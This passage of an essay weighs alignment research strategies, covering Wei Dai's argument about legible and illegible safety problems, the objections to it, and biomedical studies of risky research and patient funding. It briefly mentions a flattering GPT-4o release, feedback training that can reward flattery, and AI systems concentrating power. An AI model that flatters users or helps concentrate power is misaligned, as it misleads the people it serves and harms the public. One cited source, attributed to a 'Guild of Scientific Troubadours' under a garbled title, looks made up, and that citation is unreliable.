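He gave no examples at first, because he expected most readers to dismiss any problem that was truly illegible. After many requests, he published a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the risks that AI systems will coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated, and that they will make catastrophic philosophical mistakes.

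Suppose a company won't release a very capable system until it has solved a problem it recognises, which will take five years. Another problem, which it doesn't recognise, will take six. If additional researchers solve the recognised problem in three years, the company will release the system with three years of work left on the other problem instead of one year. But if competition would have made the company release the system after three years anyway, the additional researchers have only made the system safer.

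The argument therefore depends on whether leaders wait, and several people doubted that they do. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that companies under competitive pressure would release a system even if clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Wei Dai answered that people could restrict his argument to the problems that do delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but it may then apply to very few problems. Companies do sometimes act on a problem they recognise. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, but only after releasing it.

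One commenter replied with the example of Carlsmith himself, who was going to work on a document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because this document was poor, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter also thought the best time to work on a problem may be shortly after it becomes legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in experiments and test solutions.

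Wei Dai anticipated another objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano. Researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can work on a less legible one, such as aligning far more capable systems. Dai questioned how strong that dependence is, and asked whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. Someone else pointed out that legibility is a matter of degree. If leaders only half understand a problem, working on a solution may be a good way to explain it to them.

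Wentworth found this argument against good work suspicious because it depends on other people responding to the work badly. Wei Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable also depends on how other people respond. Wentworth himself worried that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was learning from human feedback, presumably because it can reward flattery. If he is right, that work does harm even if it doesn't speed up the release of any system.

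One commenter asked how anyone can tell whether people working on illegible problems are doing something worthwhile or wasting their time. MIRI's funders faced the same question. Wei Dai's argument makes it harder to answer because it gives funders a reason to distrust the projects whose progress they can see.

### Whether risky research pays

Alignment has too short a history to show whether funders and colleagues reward the right work, but biomedicine offers some data. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), an early version of a 2015 article, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans examined about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. They recorded which chemicals appeared together in each paper and whether that combination had appeared in earlier papers. Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the combinations were repeats, 12% were new combinations of known chemicals, and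 2% involved a new chemical.

Papers that contained something new received more citations on average, but they were also more likely to be ignored. Foster and colleagues could not count failed projects, because these usually produce no paper. Instead, they calculated how often the riskier projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations on average as the familiar ones. The last column of the table applies their ratios, assuming that 80% of familiar projects succeed.

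| Type of project | Average citations per published paper | Success rate needed to match familiar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Only known chemicals and combinations | 8.38 | 80% |
| At least one new combination | 11.00 | 61% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely, though they did not measure it, that risky projects succeed this often, and concluded that scientists who want citations should usually choose familiar work. If half of all familiar projects failed too, the risky ones would need success rates of only 38% and 32%.

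Scientists nevertheless take more risks than this reasoning would justify, and the researchers who studied them think these scientists hope for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 different prizes introduced new chemicals and combinations more often than other scientists. But like the biographies Hamming relied on, lists of prizewinners leave out people who took the same risks and failed. A scientist can also spend years on the central problem of her field using only familiar chemicals, so novelty is not the same as working on a bottleneck. At most, the study shows that citations may be too small a reward for risk. Where they are, researchers bear the consequences of failure themselves, while much of the benefit of success goes to everyone else.

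Different funding might shift some of that burden. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, although failure would have ended his funding. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the method worked. The reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored their advice, and he later shared a Nobel prize for the work.

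*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) studied scientists who didn't have to gamble in this way. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports biologists for five years at a time and usually renews their appointment at least once. They can change direction whenever they like, the first review is lenient, and anyone HHMI drops still receives two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project, and is hard to renew after a failure. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the study's first version followed 73 HHMI scientists, all appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. The study compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and had similar records.

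In the version revised in 2011, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. Their topics also changed more after the appointment and were more novel. They published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment, which Azoulay and colleagues interpret as a sign that they took bigger risks. This is weaker evidence of risk-taking than the new topics, because the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so the share that did this badly was about the same as the comparison group's.

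Azoulay and colleagues matched HHMI's scientists with the comparison group on what they could observe, but HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. HHMI's scientists also gained money, prestige, detailed criticism from excellent colleagues and perhaps better students, so the study can't show how much the patience itself contributed.

Alignment funders who copied HHMI would also lack two of its advantages. HHMI picked people who had already done distinguished work, and its reviewers could recognise a success. Capecchi had strong evidence within four years, and other biologists could check it. MIRI already had considerable freedom to change direction and donors willing to wait, and its main programme still failed. One failure is weak evidence against patient funding, which is supposed to allow some projects to fail. But in a field without an agreed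 test of success, patience also makes it easier to keep paying for work that is making no progress.

| Strategy | Possible cost to the researcher | Possible cost to funders and the field | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the bottleneck | Years without results, with less funding and fewer colleagues | No reliable way to tell slow progress from failure; loss of most of the work if the bottleneck is somewhere else; other people discouraged by a failure | MIRI's programme of 2017–2020, a single case that MIRI judged itself; indirect evidence from biomedicine that patient funding helps scientists who have already proved themselves |
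| Looking for general results | A long search for something out of reach; for beginners, reluctance to start at all | Theories that are too abstract to use or arrive too late; duplicated effort once the best general results are taken | Comments and individual examples, but no systematic data |
| Specialising | Finished work that becomes irrelevant | Visible output that draws people and money away from harder problems; possibly earlier release of systems with other problems unsolved | Arguments by Wentworth and Wei Dai, both disputed and neither tested |
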